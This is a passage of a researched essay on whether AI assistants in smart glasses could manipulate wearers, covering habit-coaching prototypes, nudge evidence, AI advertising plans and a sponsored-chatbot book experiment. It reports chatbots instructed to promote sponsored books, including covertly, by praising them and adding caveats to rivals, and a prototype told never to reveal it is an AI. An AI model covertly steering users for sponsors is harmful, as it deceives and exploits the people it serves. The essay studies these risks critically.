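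Three staged scenarios demonstrate Mirai. In the first, a user reaches for a soda and hears "My body deserves better than this" in her own voice. When she then reaches for a chocolate bar, the voice steers her to an apple. In the second, it gets her to put down her phone and later to take a break. In the third, she falters while asking her boss for a promotion, and the voice supplies an example of her work to mention.

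These scenarios show what the system is for, but they are not evidence that it changes behaviour. Fang and colleagues ran no user study and left a long field study to future work. The prototype used an ordinary webcam and headphones rather than glasses. Its three processing stages took 0.92 seconds on average, not counting network delays. The system also needs about two seconds to collect a batch of frames, so the user may have opened the can before it responds.

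They chose the cloned voice because earlier studies had found that people pay more attention to their own voice and remember more of what it says. They don't know whether the effect would fade with repetition, or whether daily remarks from an idealised self would build confidence or cause inner conflict.

### Help in judging what other people say

Other builders want to help the wearer think. In *Wearable Reasoner*, Danry and colleagues (2020) tested a device that signals whether a speaker has backed up a claim with evidence. The device used Bose audio glasses and a phone that turned speech into text, according to Bild's *Trust Me, I'm an AI*. Its classifier, trained on claims and evidence about 58 divisive topics, was right about 90 percent of the time.

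In the experiment, participants listened to arguments on divisive social issues. The device either told them only whether each claim had supporting evidence or also explained why. Participants rated how far they agreed with each claim, how reasonable it was and how willing they would be to donate to an organisation that backed it. When the feedback included an explanation, they found claims with evidence significantly more reasonable than claims without it, and agreed with them more. MIT Media Lab's *Wearable Reasoner* page reports no corresponding effect on willingness to donate.

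Danry and colleagues call this enhanced rationality, which is fair if the evidence is good. But the device only checks whether a speaker has offered evidence, so a misleading statistic could pass. The result also shows that a short comment in the ear can shift people's opinions on divisive issues, which could be useful in political campaigning as well as in teaching.

*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, including Danry, 2026) tested a watch that buzzes and displays a brief correction when a false claim comes up. Thirty-four students and staff at a Singapore university watched short videos containing true and false claims, once with the watch and once without. They could pause and search the web both times. The researchers had scheduled the buzzes in advance, with some deliberate errors, to imitate an AI fact-checker that is right 87.5 percent of the time.

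Average belief in the false claims fell from 3.61 to 2.38 on a seven-point scale with the watch, and ended at 3.92 without it. Belief in true claims was about the same either way at the end. Real conversation would be harder, because a working system has to pick out the claims itself. MIT Media Lab reports that its prototype responded correctly in 40 of 50 tricky cases, about 3.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking.

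### What blind and deaf wearers gain

The case for these devices is easiest to make for people with impaired sight or hearing. Fang and colleagues cite two systems for blind and low-vision people. WorldScribe gives them live descriptions of their surroundings, and AiSee puts a camera on a bone-conduction headset to help them shop for groceries. For deaf people, glasses with a display can caption a conversation while the wearer keeps looking at the speaker's face. In these uses, the wearer's goal is usually clear, and continuous sensing has an obvious purpose.

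Blind wearers are more exposed than sighted ones if the assistant serves someone else. If it leaves out a cheaper brand, a blind shopper may have no quick way to find out, while a sighted shopper can notice the brand on the shelf.

### The same machinery with another objective

The main objection to the builders' case is that a wearable assistant works equally well for whoever sets its goal. In Mirai, the goal is a line of text that the developers insert into a template. Someone could replace "maintain a nutritious diet" with an instruction to favour one company's energy bars, and the camera, the classifier and the cloned voice would work as before. Companies have a reason to want this. Fogg told MIT Technology Review that, whatever the business model, "you have to be able to influence behavior to succeed".

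The planted errors in the watch experiment provide some evidence for the objection. When the watch wrongly buzzed at a true claim, belief in that claim fell by about one point, whereas belief in true claims without a buzz rose by about 1.5 points. A correct buzz lowered belief in a false claim by about 1.5 points, so a false alarm was about two-thirds as effective as a real one. There were only 31 false alarms, and the participants knew they were in a study. Still, anyone who controlled the buzzes could probably have made these participants doubt true statements as well as false ones. One participant, a trained physicist, became suspicious when the watch stayed silent during a claim about a car powered by radio waves, but most wearers won't be experts on most subjects.

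People often judge advice by asking who is giving it and what that person stands to gain. A further worry is that a sentence beginning with "I", in the wearer's own voice, may not prompt those questions. Mirai's instructions add to the problem because they require the model never to say that it is an AI assistant, and to use small conversational noises to sound realistic. The wearer set the system up and hears the voice through headphones, so at first she will surely know where it comes from. It is unclear whether she keeps this in mind after months of use, and Fang and colleagues didn't test whether people scrutinise their own voice less than a stranger's.

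Some of the same researchers also want assistants to demand less reflection. In *Augmenting Intuition*, Danry and Maes (2026) argue that prompts to stop and think are tiring and interrupt work, and propose supporting intuition as well. That could make an assistant more pleasant to use, but it would give the wearer fewer occasions to question what it tells her.

### Rules for the makers

Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight rules for persuasive technology in 1999. They judged persuasion by its motives, methods and outcomes. For example, the ethics of urging a stranger to eat more fruit depend on whether the persuader wants to improve his health, make money for the family farm or see him fall ill from a bad piece. They held that a machine can't bear responsibility for persuasion, so its creators must answer for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted.

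Their golden rule is that creators should never try to persuade people of anything the creators themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. Two of the other rules protect privacy. Another forbids misinforming people, even for their own good, so a bathroom scale shouldn't understate a girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder. A further rule requires creators to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes.

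An assistant secretly working for an energy-bar company would break the disclosure rule and probably the golden rule. Mirai does much better, but when its voice says "I'll stick with the apples", it announces a decision that the wearer hasn't made yet. The disclosure rule also allows secrecy where openness would significantly undermine "an otherwise ethical goal". A company convinced that it was helping its customers could use this exception to hide how it times its suggestions.

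### When the wearer chooses the goal

The builders' best reply is that the assistant's influence is acceptable if the wearer chooses its goal, can see what that goal is, and can withdraw it. The assistant is then like a friend she has asked to stop her from ordering a third drink. He interferes with what she wants at the bar, but she knows why and can call it off. The café story meets these conditions in the version where she asked for a place to rest, but not in the version with the secret payment.

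Wearers can withdraw a goal most easily when the device has an obvious off state. In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) tested an assistant that people wear behind the ear for a single task and then take off. Their six participants felt more in control and saw removing the device as a clear end to its involvement. However, some wanted it to be more proactive, and the sessions lasted at most half an hour. Participants in the watch study asked for an on/off switch.

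But an off switch doesn't show whether the wearer has changed her mind. When she reaches for the chocolate, she may be giving in to habit or may have decided that one bar on her birthday is fine. Mirai treats both as lapses. A broad goal also leaves the assistant a lot of discretion. "Eat healthily" is compatible with an apple, a salad or a sponsored energy bar, so a company could steer her purchases without departing from the goal she chose.

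The case is weakest when the assistant infers the wearer's goal. *AI for Service* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI glasses meant to anticipate needs the wearer hasn't expressed. In one example, a traveller arrives at Cinque Terre on the Italian coast, and the system suggests restaurants and a wine-tasting route because he has searched for European holidays, watched food documentaries and often bought wine. He may well be delighted, but he never set this goal, and he can't easily withdraw a goal he doesn't know the system has given him.

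Inferring goals from habits also weakens the builders' own argument, which began with the gap between what people do and what they intend. If that gap is as wide as they believe, someone's purchases are a poor guide to his goals. A traveller who bought wine every week but has just decided to stop drinking would get the same suggestion. The glasses could ask him before adopting a goal, which would give him back the choice, but each question would interrupt him again.

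## The case that fears of manipulation are exaggerated

Sceptics doubt that the wearer will respond much to what an assistant tells her. Rosenberg and the builders of habit assistants both expect that she will, though they disagree about who will set the assistant's goal. Campaigners, advertisers and governments have spent decades trying to change what people do, often with disappointing results, and sceptics see little reason to expect AI to do far better. Their evidence comes from elections, advertising and official letters, so it is debatable how far it applies to a voice in the ear.

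### People consider who is talking

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are good at working out whom to trust. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him about the book, says he thinks we are "much too hard rather than too easy to influence". In his view, religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much.

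Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this to AI and elections. Following Mercier, they say that people check whether a new claim fits what they already know, whether there are good arguments for it, and whether its source is reliable and well-intentioned. A wearer who knows that a café pays for recommendations should therefore discount them. When people misjudge claims, they tend to be too suspicious. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but doubted too much of the true news.

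Checking the source only works if the wearer knows whose interests the assistant serves. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) contrasts a used-car salesman, whose profit motive is obvious, with an invisible pitch in a voice that sounds like a trusted friend. A wearer who believes the assistant works for her may be as vigilant as Mercier says and still trust it when she shouldn't.

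Simon and Altay answer these fears by looking at couples. Few people are closer than long-term partners, yet there is limited evidence that people change their political views to match a partner's. Couples agree mainly because people choose partners who already think as they do. If even a spouse can't persuade someone to leave their political party, a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

This argument is good for politics but weaker for shopping. Party loyalty often forms early in life and affects how voters judge what they hear later, but hardly anyone is that loyal to a café. Simon and Altay's evidence on repetition is that people tend to believe claims they have heard before, unless they distrust the source. That is much less reassuring about an assistant the wearer relies on every day than about a stranger's political advertisements.

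### Advertising and rival messages

The advertising studies that Simon and Altay collect are the sceptics' strongest evidence. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They also ran nine new experiments, in which the average effect was again zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and detected only small differences in turnout. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or what people thought of the candidates.

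Commercial advertising is slightly more effective. A meta-analysis of brand advertising found an average short-term elasticity of 0.12, so a company that spends 10 percent more on advertising sells about 1.2 percent more. The median was only 0.05, and advertising elasticity has been falling.

The experiments only partly support the explanation that rival messages cancel out because voters hear from both sides. Removing all the ads might change nothing either because they had no effect or because the two sides' ads had offset each other. In the eight-month trial, though, the extra ads did very little, and the rest of the campaign can't have cancelled their effect, because it reached both the people who saw them and those who didn't.

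The wearer may hear no rival message through the glasses, because a competing café can't respond in the same conversation unless the company that runs the assistant lets it. Simon and Altay acknowledge that chatbots often give a single answer where a search engine offers a range, but reply that people still come across other views elsewhere. That seems right for a sighted wearer on a street full of cafés, but it is less reassuring when the assistant offers to book a flight and she never sees the other fares.

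Their case also relies heavily on how hard it is to reach people. Attention is scarce, a message has to be noticed before it can persuade, and getting many people to sit through a chatbot conversation costs more than ordinary campaigning. They accept that such conversations can change minds, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that large trials have since found this for political opinions. A worn assistant removes much of the cost of reaching people, because the wearer has already put it on for other reasons.

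### Taking the glasses off

Wearers can take off their glasses if the assistant annoys them, so a company whose assistant pestered people would lose both its customers and its sales channel. Simon and Altay cite studies in which people disliked messages that were too closely tailored to them, and grew more sceptical of persuasive ads as they saw more of them. People also tire of frequent notifications, so a wearer may start ignoring the assistant long before she takes it off.

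The backlash against camera glasses in 2026 is some evidence that people stop wearing devices they find objectionable. In July, Bell (2026) reported in Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that online criticism was affecting whether people wore Meta's glasses and how they used them. In November, Fisher's *The biggest disadvantages of using AI glasses* (2026) named privacy and safety as the problems, but acknowledged the benefits for disabled and ageing people.

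But people who reject the glasses over privacy may still like the assistant's advice. A woman might leave hers at home because her friends dislike being filmed, even if she is delighted with what the assistant tells her. She can see her friends' disapproval but not that a recommendation was slanted, so the threat of removal should restrain nagging much better than it restrains manipulation. It could even make manipulation harder to spot, since a company that wants its glasses worn all day has a reason to drop the suggestions that irritate people and keep the ones they accept without noticing. The threat is also much weaker from people who depend on the glasses, such as a blind man who uses them to read labels, than from someone who mostly listens to podcasts.

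### How much nudges change

The sceptics' fourth argument is that impressive effects in studies shrink in ordinary life. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) calls this a "voltage drop", a term from the economist John List. The fullest evidence comes from nudges, which resemble much of what an assistant would do, such as reminding people of things and choosing which option to mention first.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. The d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 67 percent of nudged people do better than the un-nudged average, compared with 50 percent if nudges have no effect.

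Mertens and colleagues noted moderate publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it was severe. They reanalysed the data by averaging over many statistical models of how studies go missing, giving more weight to the models that best predict the data. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would put about 52 percent of nudged people above the un-nudged average.

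| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Bayes factor for no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Information, such as telling people what others do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.8 |
| Structure, such as changing the default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.1 |

In the last column, a Bayes factor above 10 is strong evidence that the average effect is zero, and one near 1 is inconclusive. The data therefore don't show that nudges as a whole have no effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, they found weak evidence for a small effect of 0.11.

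A spoken fact or reminder from glasses belongs to the two kinds of nudge that had the weakest effects in the table. An assistant that decides which three cafés to mention, or books one unless the wearer objects, changes the structure of the choice, and the evidence on that kind of nudge is inconclusive. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also reports average effects near zero, from -0.01 to 0.08, using three other corrections, but it names defaults as an exception.

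An average can also hide wide variation. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, objects to averaging nudges at all when the studies measure such different things. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the published estimates are positive, and that the corrected average is near zero only because the models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. That assumption implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. Perhaps most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot, which would produce much the same published record. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the positive true effects average 0.26.

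That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the positive half of any spread of results has a positive average, even if nudges do nothing overall. A government can't use it to predict whether its next nudge will work. The average effect of all nudges matters much less to a company that can test prompts across all its wearers and keep the few that increase sales.

Governments have run trials on a similar scale. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with all eligible trials from two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for public agencies. A typical trial changed the wording of a letter or email, for example to encourage members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. The units shared every result, so failed trials were not left out. The table also draws on the paper's 2020 version.

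| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Took the desired action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Nudges' measured effects are five-sixths smaller outside research, mostly because the published estimates are too high. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Small trials can detect only large effects, so if journals mostly publish trials that detected something, the published effects will be too large. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For instance, the academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails. An assistant that speaks to someone in front of a shelf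 falls somewhere between the two.

The 1.4 points may also understate what nudges can do, because the units could rarely change defaults and the figure averages weaker versions of the nudges with the best ones. Michael Hallsworth works for one of the two units, so he has an interest in the answer. He argues in *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate* (Behavioral Scientist, 2022) that these trials show real effects with publication bias "taken off the table", and he is right that a complete set of trials is better evidence than a statistical correction for missing ones.

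Later reviews also find small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, including some of financial incentives and training, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) put the average effect of such programmes at zero. But when the analysis left out models that treat larger effects in small studies as a sign of bias, the evidence no longer favoured either an effect or no effect.

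Small effects can still matter when a company reaches millions of people at almost no cost. If each of the 7 million pairs of smart glasses that Meta sold in 2025 had one wearer, and a single suggestion worked as well as the average government nudge, about 98,000 more people would follow it. That many people could be worth a lot to a café chain or decide a close election. On the simplest reading, though, the other 986 wearers in every thousand would do what they would have done anyway. An assistant could therefore shift a market or a vote with far less control over individuals than Rosenberg's thermostat comparison suggests.

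### The facts in dispute

Rosenberg, the builders and the sceptics differ partly over values, such as how much steering a person may reasonably accept in return for help. They also disagree about facts that experiments could settle:

1. Whether wearers notice when a sponsor has shaped a suggestion. Rosenberg expects them not to, while the sceptics' argument about vigilance requires them at least to suspect it.
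2. Whether an assistant that knows the wearer and speaks to her is much more convincing than the same words on a screen. Simon and Altay think that tailoring a message adds little.
3. Whether a well-timed prompt changes behaviour, and for how long. The builders need an effect that lasts for months, but a sponsor may need only one purchase.
4. Whether frequent prompts capture the wearer's attention or teach her to ignore them.
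5. Whether an assistant that records her day can alter what she remembers. People check new claims against what they already know, so this would weaken the very defence that Mercier relies on.
6. Whether labels, off switches and limits on data protect wearers in practice. The builders' case depends on the wearer being able to see the assistant's goal and withdraw it, and Rosenberg doubts that she could resist a persuasive loop even if she knew about it.

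## Whether a sponsored assistant can steer purchases unnoticed

Whether wearers would notice a sponsor's influence matters only if companies have a reason to sell that influence. By December 2026, Meta and OpenAI were using people's conversations with AI to choose which ads to show them, and Google was hiring someone to build a similar system.

### From conversations to advertisements

On 16 December 2025, Meta started using people's typed and spoken exchanges with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads on its platforms. For example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking may then see ads for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). The announcement covers voice chats with Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's glasses. It doesn't mention the glasses, but press reports at the time said they were included.

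Facebook also revised its privacy policy that month. According to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the company now collects prompts, responses, requested actions, feedback and whatever other people tell the AI about a user. Facebook could therefore add to the advertising profile of a user who has never owned the glasses if, for example, her brother asks his pair what to buy her.

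Meta says it doesn't choose ads based on what people tell the assistant about their health, ethnicity, sexuality, union membership, or religious, philosophical or political beliefs. It keeps WhatsApp chats separate unless the user has linked that account to their other accounts. The change applied in "most regions" but, according to press reports, excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at launch. Users elsewhere can adjust their ad preferences, but the announcement doesn't mention a way to keep AI conversations out of ad targeting entirely.

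Meta also says it uses the microphone only with permission and while the person is "actively using a feature" that needs it. This limits what glasses with a wake word can collect for advertising. It would limit an always-available assistant much less, because the assistant itself would be a feature in use all day.

In Rosenberg's terms, Meta has improved its sensing but still tries to influence people through labelled ads in a feed. The change doesn't put ads into the assistant's answers or make the assistant recommend a shop that pays.

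In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads "do not influence the answers" and that they are labelled and visually separate. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that uses several turns of conversation to infer what the user wants, and runs an auction among advertisers.

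OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the company's advertising business reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says the company had also expanded the tools advertisers use to measure whether their ads work. Advertisers can use those measurements to adjust their ads and try again.

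OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out some of what Calo feared. The company says it doesn't place ads in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and it may remove ads that imitate ChatGPT's voice. To keep ads out of these conversations, OpenAI needs software that can recognise vulnerable people, and a company that wanted to exploit them would need the same software. The policy's examples don't include ordinary tiredness, which triggered the suggestion in the café story.

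It is also unclear how OpenAI's separation of ads from answers would work in an earpiece. On a screen, the ad appears in its own box. A voice assistant would have to mark the ad with a different voice, a tone or the word "sponsored", and the wearer would hear it in the same audio stream as the advice.

Google has been more hesitant. Its head of advertising said in December 2025 that the company had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, but by April 2026 its chief business officer was open to the idea. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to build ads for Gemini. The job includes developing models that combine clues from several messages to detect when someone might want to buy something. According to the listing, paid content should be clearly distinguishable.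 Google had set no launch date. A likely motive is that AI searches earn Google less than traditional ones, according to *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026). Google also plans to put Gemini in its glasses.

Amazon, which bought the maker of the Bee wristband, already sells top spots in its shopping results. In July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising could eventually play a part in conversations with its assistant, Alexa+.

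### What a sponsor would be paying for

Critics argue that users' trust is more valuable for these companies to sell than ad space beside a conversation. In *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, an essay for WIRED, Kate Crawford (2024) predicted that people would soon talk routinely to agents that know their schedules, their friends and where they go. She argued that companies design such agents to charm people into relying on them everywhere, and that speaking aloud makes the relationship feel even closer. In her view, the comfort of using these agents comes from an illusion that they are "on our side".

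In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) names the problem that arises when people trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the possible harms. He treats trust as a source of unequal power, because the company decides what to do once a user has lowered her guard.

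A café that buys a radio ad gets a few seconds of the listener's time. If it paid for a recommendation from her assistant, it would also benefit from the trust she had developed in the assistant over months of correct directions.

A company that let sponsors pay for its assistant's answers would risk losing users' trust, which gives it some reason to refuse. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those ads were labelled and kept outside the answers. Users might react very differently if they learned that someone had paid for the answer itself. Crawford and Erickson explain why a trusted assistant might be good at selling, but they don't measure how much it could sell.

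### Choosing a book from a sponsored chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot could steer people who were choosing something they expected to receive. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40.

For each person, the researchers' software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

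One group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time. Everyone else told a chatbot what they felt like reading, and it searched the catalogue and showed a swipeable row of five books, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five randomly assigned models: two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). The table shows how the researchers promoted the sponsored books in each condition and what happened.

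| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Top of each page, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% | -1.2 points |
| Chat, placement | First in the row, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% | -3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | Model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | -5.2 points |
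| Chat, persuasion with labels | Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% | -5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Model told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | About -5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers told the model to persuade, about 34 more people in every hundred chose a sponsored book than when the chatbot merely listed it first. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another in any condition.

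This effect is far larger than the 1.4 percentage points that DellaVigna and Linos found for government nudges, but the two figures measure different things. The government teams were trying to get people to do something they might not have done at all. Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, so the chatbot only had to affect which one, and most readers would probably be happy with several of the five. The result suggests that a sponsored assistant could move a lot of business from one café to another. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant could get someone who was heading home to stop at a café.

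The experiment isn't evidence that ChatGPT's current ads manipulate people. If OpenAI keeps its ads out of the answers, they are more like the placement conditions, where steering was weak. But the chatbots that got 26.8 percent and 61.2 percent differed only in their instructions, which users never saw. A company could change the instructions of an assistant in glasses in the same way, without altering anything the wearer can inspect.

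### Praise for one book, caveats for the rest

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and his colleagues defined eleven strategies, six for making a book more appealing and five for making it less appealing. Two researchers developed these strategies by reading samples of conversations. Three other language models then labelled all 1,207 conversations in which the chatbot had tried to persuade, and the researchers counted a strategy only when all three models agreed.

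In the condition with open persuasion and no labels, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in the models' descriptions of the sponsored book than in those of the other books. The models were also 65 points more likely to tie the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes, and 43 points more likely to add flattering claims that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue, for instance about its critical reception. Outright falsehoods, such as an invented award, were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

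The models described the other four books less favorably. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to describe it flatly, without giving a reason to read it. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book.

The caveats and flat descriptions were most strongly associated with success, ahead of personalisation. Lavish praise showed no clear association, possibly because the models used it almost every time, which left little to compare. These are correlations, since the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, and easily swayed readers might have prompted more of these tactics.

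If the pattern holds, an auditor who checked only for false claims would miss most of the steering, because an assistant can promote one café by truthfully mentioning that the other gets noisy. To find the bias, the auditor would have to compare how the assistant talks about paying and non-paying cafés over many walks.

When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the models personalised less, gave the other books nearly as much attention as the sponsored ones, and cut the difference in length to 29 words. Sales of sponsored books fell by about a third, but 40.7 percent of people still chose one, well above the 26.8 percent with placement alone, so a company that feared exposure could accept the loss.

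### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of those named books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

The score therefore reflects both whether participants noticed bias and whether they identified the promoted book. Under open persuasion, 22.3 percent of participants reported bias, and their answers were 80.1 percent accurate. Multiplying the two gives the 17.9 percent in the table. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, 14.6 percent reported bias, and their answers were 68 percent accurate. Most participants failed because they never became suspicious, but those who did usually knew which book the chatbot was promoting.

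The low scores for placement are less worrying than they seem because there was little steering to detect. The few people who suspected something on the search page named sponsored books only 24.4 percent of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

These results count against the sceptics' expectation that people will be on guard. The participants were in a commercial setting, using an effusive chatbot that nobody had vouched for, yet more than three-quarters reported no bias. Mercier could reply that people have little reason to be vigilant about a free book and might look harder at a recommendation for a mortgage.

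The concealed version is plainly manipulation under the definition Carroll and his co-authors propose, because the researchers gave the model an aim and told it to hide it. It fits the account in *Online Manipulation* less well because, although the influence was hidden, the model didn't obviously exploit a weakness in how people make decisions, unless trusting a helpful adviser counts as one.

### What the labels did

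The researchers warned participants in the labelled condition beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared next to those books throughout. Even so, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without the warning and labels. The difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant.

Labels may still have some effect. The uncertainty around the estimate runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. By the earlier rule of thumb for comparing two success rates, reliably detecting a difference of 5.7 points takes about 1,200 people in each group, three times as many as the researchers had. They also ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants. The data are fairly strong evidence that labels don't bring choices back to the level of placement alone, since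 the labelled group remained almost 29 points above it.

The detection score was only 35.1 percent in this condition, even though the sponsored books were labeled on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but didn't connect them with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, the score understates how many people knew that a book was sponsored, though it may accurately reflect how many understood that the advice was biased as a result. The label identified the sponsored book but didn't disclose that the lukewarm remarks about the other four were part of the same sales pitch. The models promoted sponsored books just as hard with labels as without, and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

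Some readers may have understood the label and taken the sponsored book anyway. A person who knows that a publisher paid for a recommendation can reasonably do so if the book sounds good and costs her nothing. The label would then have informed her choice without changing the sales figures. The experiment can't distinguish her from someone who ignored the label.

### A book or a dollar

The researchers also tested whether people valued the books that the chatbot had talked them into by letting each participant keep the selected book or take a $1 bonus instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, depending on the condition, with no significant differences. People who had faced active persuasion kept the book at least as often as people who had used the search page.

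Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction. A more cautious reading is that hardly anyone was strongly convinced, since roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. The test shows that persuasion didn't leave people with books they valued less, but not that the persuaded readers would have bought the books with their own money.

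The researchers then told participants what the experiment was about and which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and a dollar. The share keeping the book barely changed in the search condition. It fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels, so around one in eight of those who had kept their book gave it up. Some people evidently objected to the steering once they understood it, even though the book was the same, but most did not object enough to give it up.

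The experiment therefore found little evidence of harm to buyers. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, which wouldn't happen in a real market. The sellers most willing to pay for recommendations may be those with high margins or with products that don't sell on merit, in which case the same steering would harm buyers more. Advertisers could also sponsor only the products that suit a particular customer, which might make the persuasion stronger and the purchase better.

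### From a screen to an earpiece

Current models can promote one option and undersell the others on request, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to glasses, which rely on the same kind of model. Participants also had to take the chatbot's descriptions largely on trust, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. The experiment is therefore fairly close to the situation of a wearer who is walking past a row of cafés and won't stop to read reviews, though it represents shopping on a laptop poorly.

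The move from text to speech could change the result in either direction. At a normal speaking pace, the 67 extra words for a sponsored book would take almost half a minute. Few wearers would listen that long to a recommendation for coffee, so a spoken pitch has to be shorter. On the other hand, readers could see all five books and swipe back to one the chatbot had played down. A wearer without a display may hear only one or two options, and she can't reconsider a café that the assistant never mentioned. The book experiment didn't test omission, because the chatbot always displayed every result.

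The study took about eleven minutes, while a wearer may hear suggestions for years and have many more chances to notice the bias. If each new session gave every wearer an independent 22.3 percent chance of noticing, 92 percent would have noticed at least once after ten sessions. If instead the same, more alert people noticed every time, the figure would stay at 22.3 percent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and it greatly affects whether a company could keep such a scheme going. One wearer who notices can also tell the others.

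The participants had never used this chatbot before, although about three-quarters used some AI assistant at least a few times a week. The experiment therefore shows that a company can have a large effect on small choices without first spending months building trust. A familiar assistant may still sell more, as Crawford and Erickson would expect. Most research on whether personal knowledge and a voice add to an assistant's influence has studied political opinions rather than purchases.

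The participants had little at stake, as when buying a coffee but not a flight or a phone contract. They had also come to choose something, whereas a proactive assistant would often interrupt someone who wasn't shopping and may just say no.

### A trial on glasses

A field trial could settle much of this, and none appears to have been published. Outside researchers could build the assistant themselves, since the VisionClaw team has already connected Meta's glasses to a model and an agent of its own choosing. They would give people the glasses for two months and let them spend their own money in real shops and cafés. For each wearer, the software would mark a fifth of the nearby businesses as sponsored at random, as in the book experiment. It would then assign the wearer to one of four groups:

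- **Neutral voice:** the assistant describes all businesses alike.
- **Sponsored voice:** it favours the marked ones and may leave others out.
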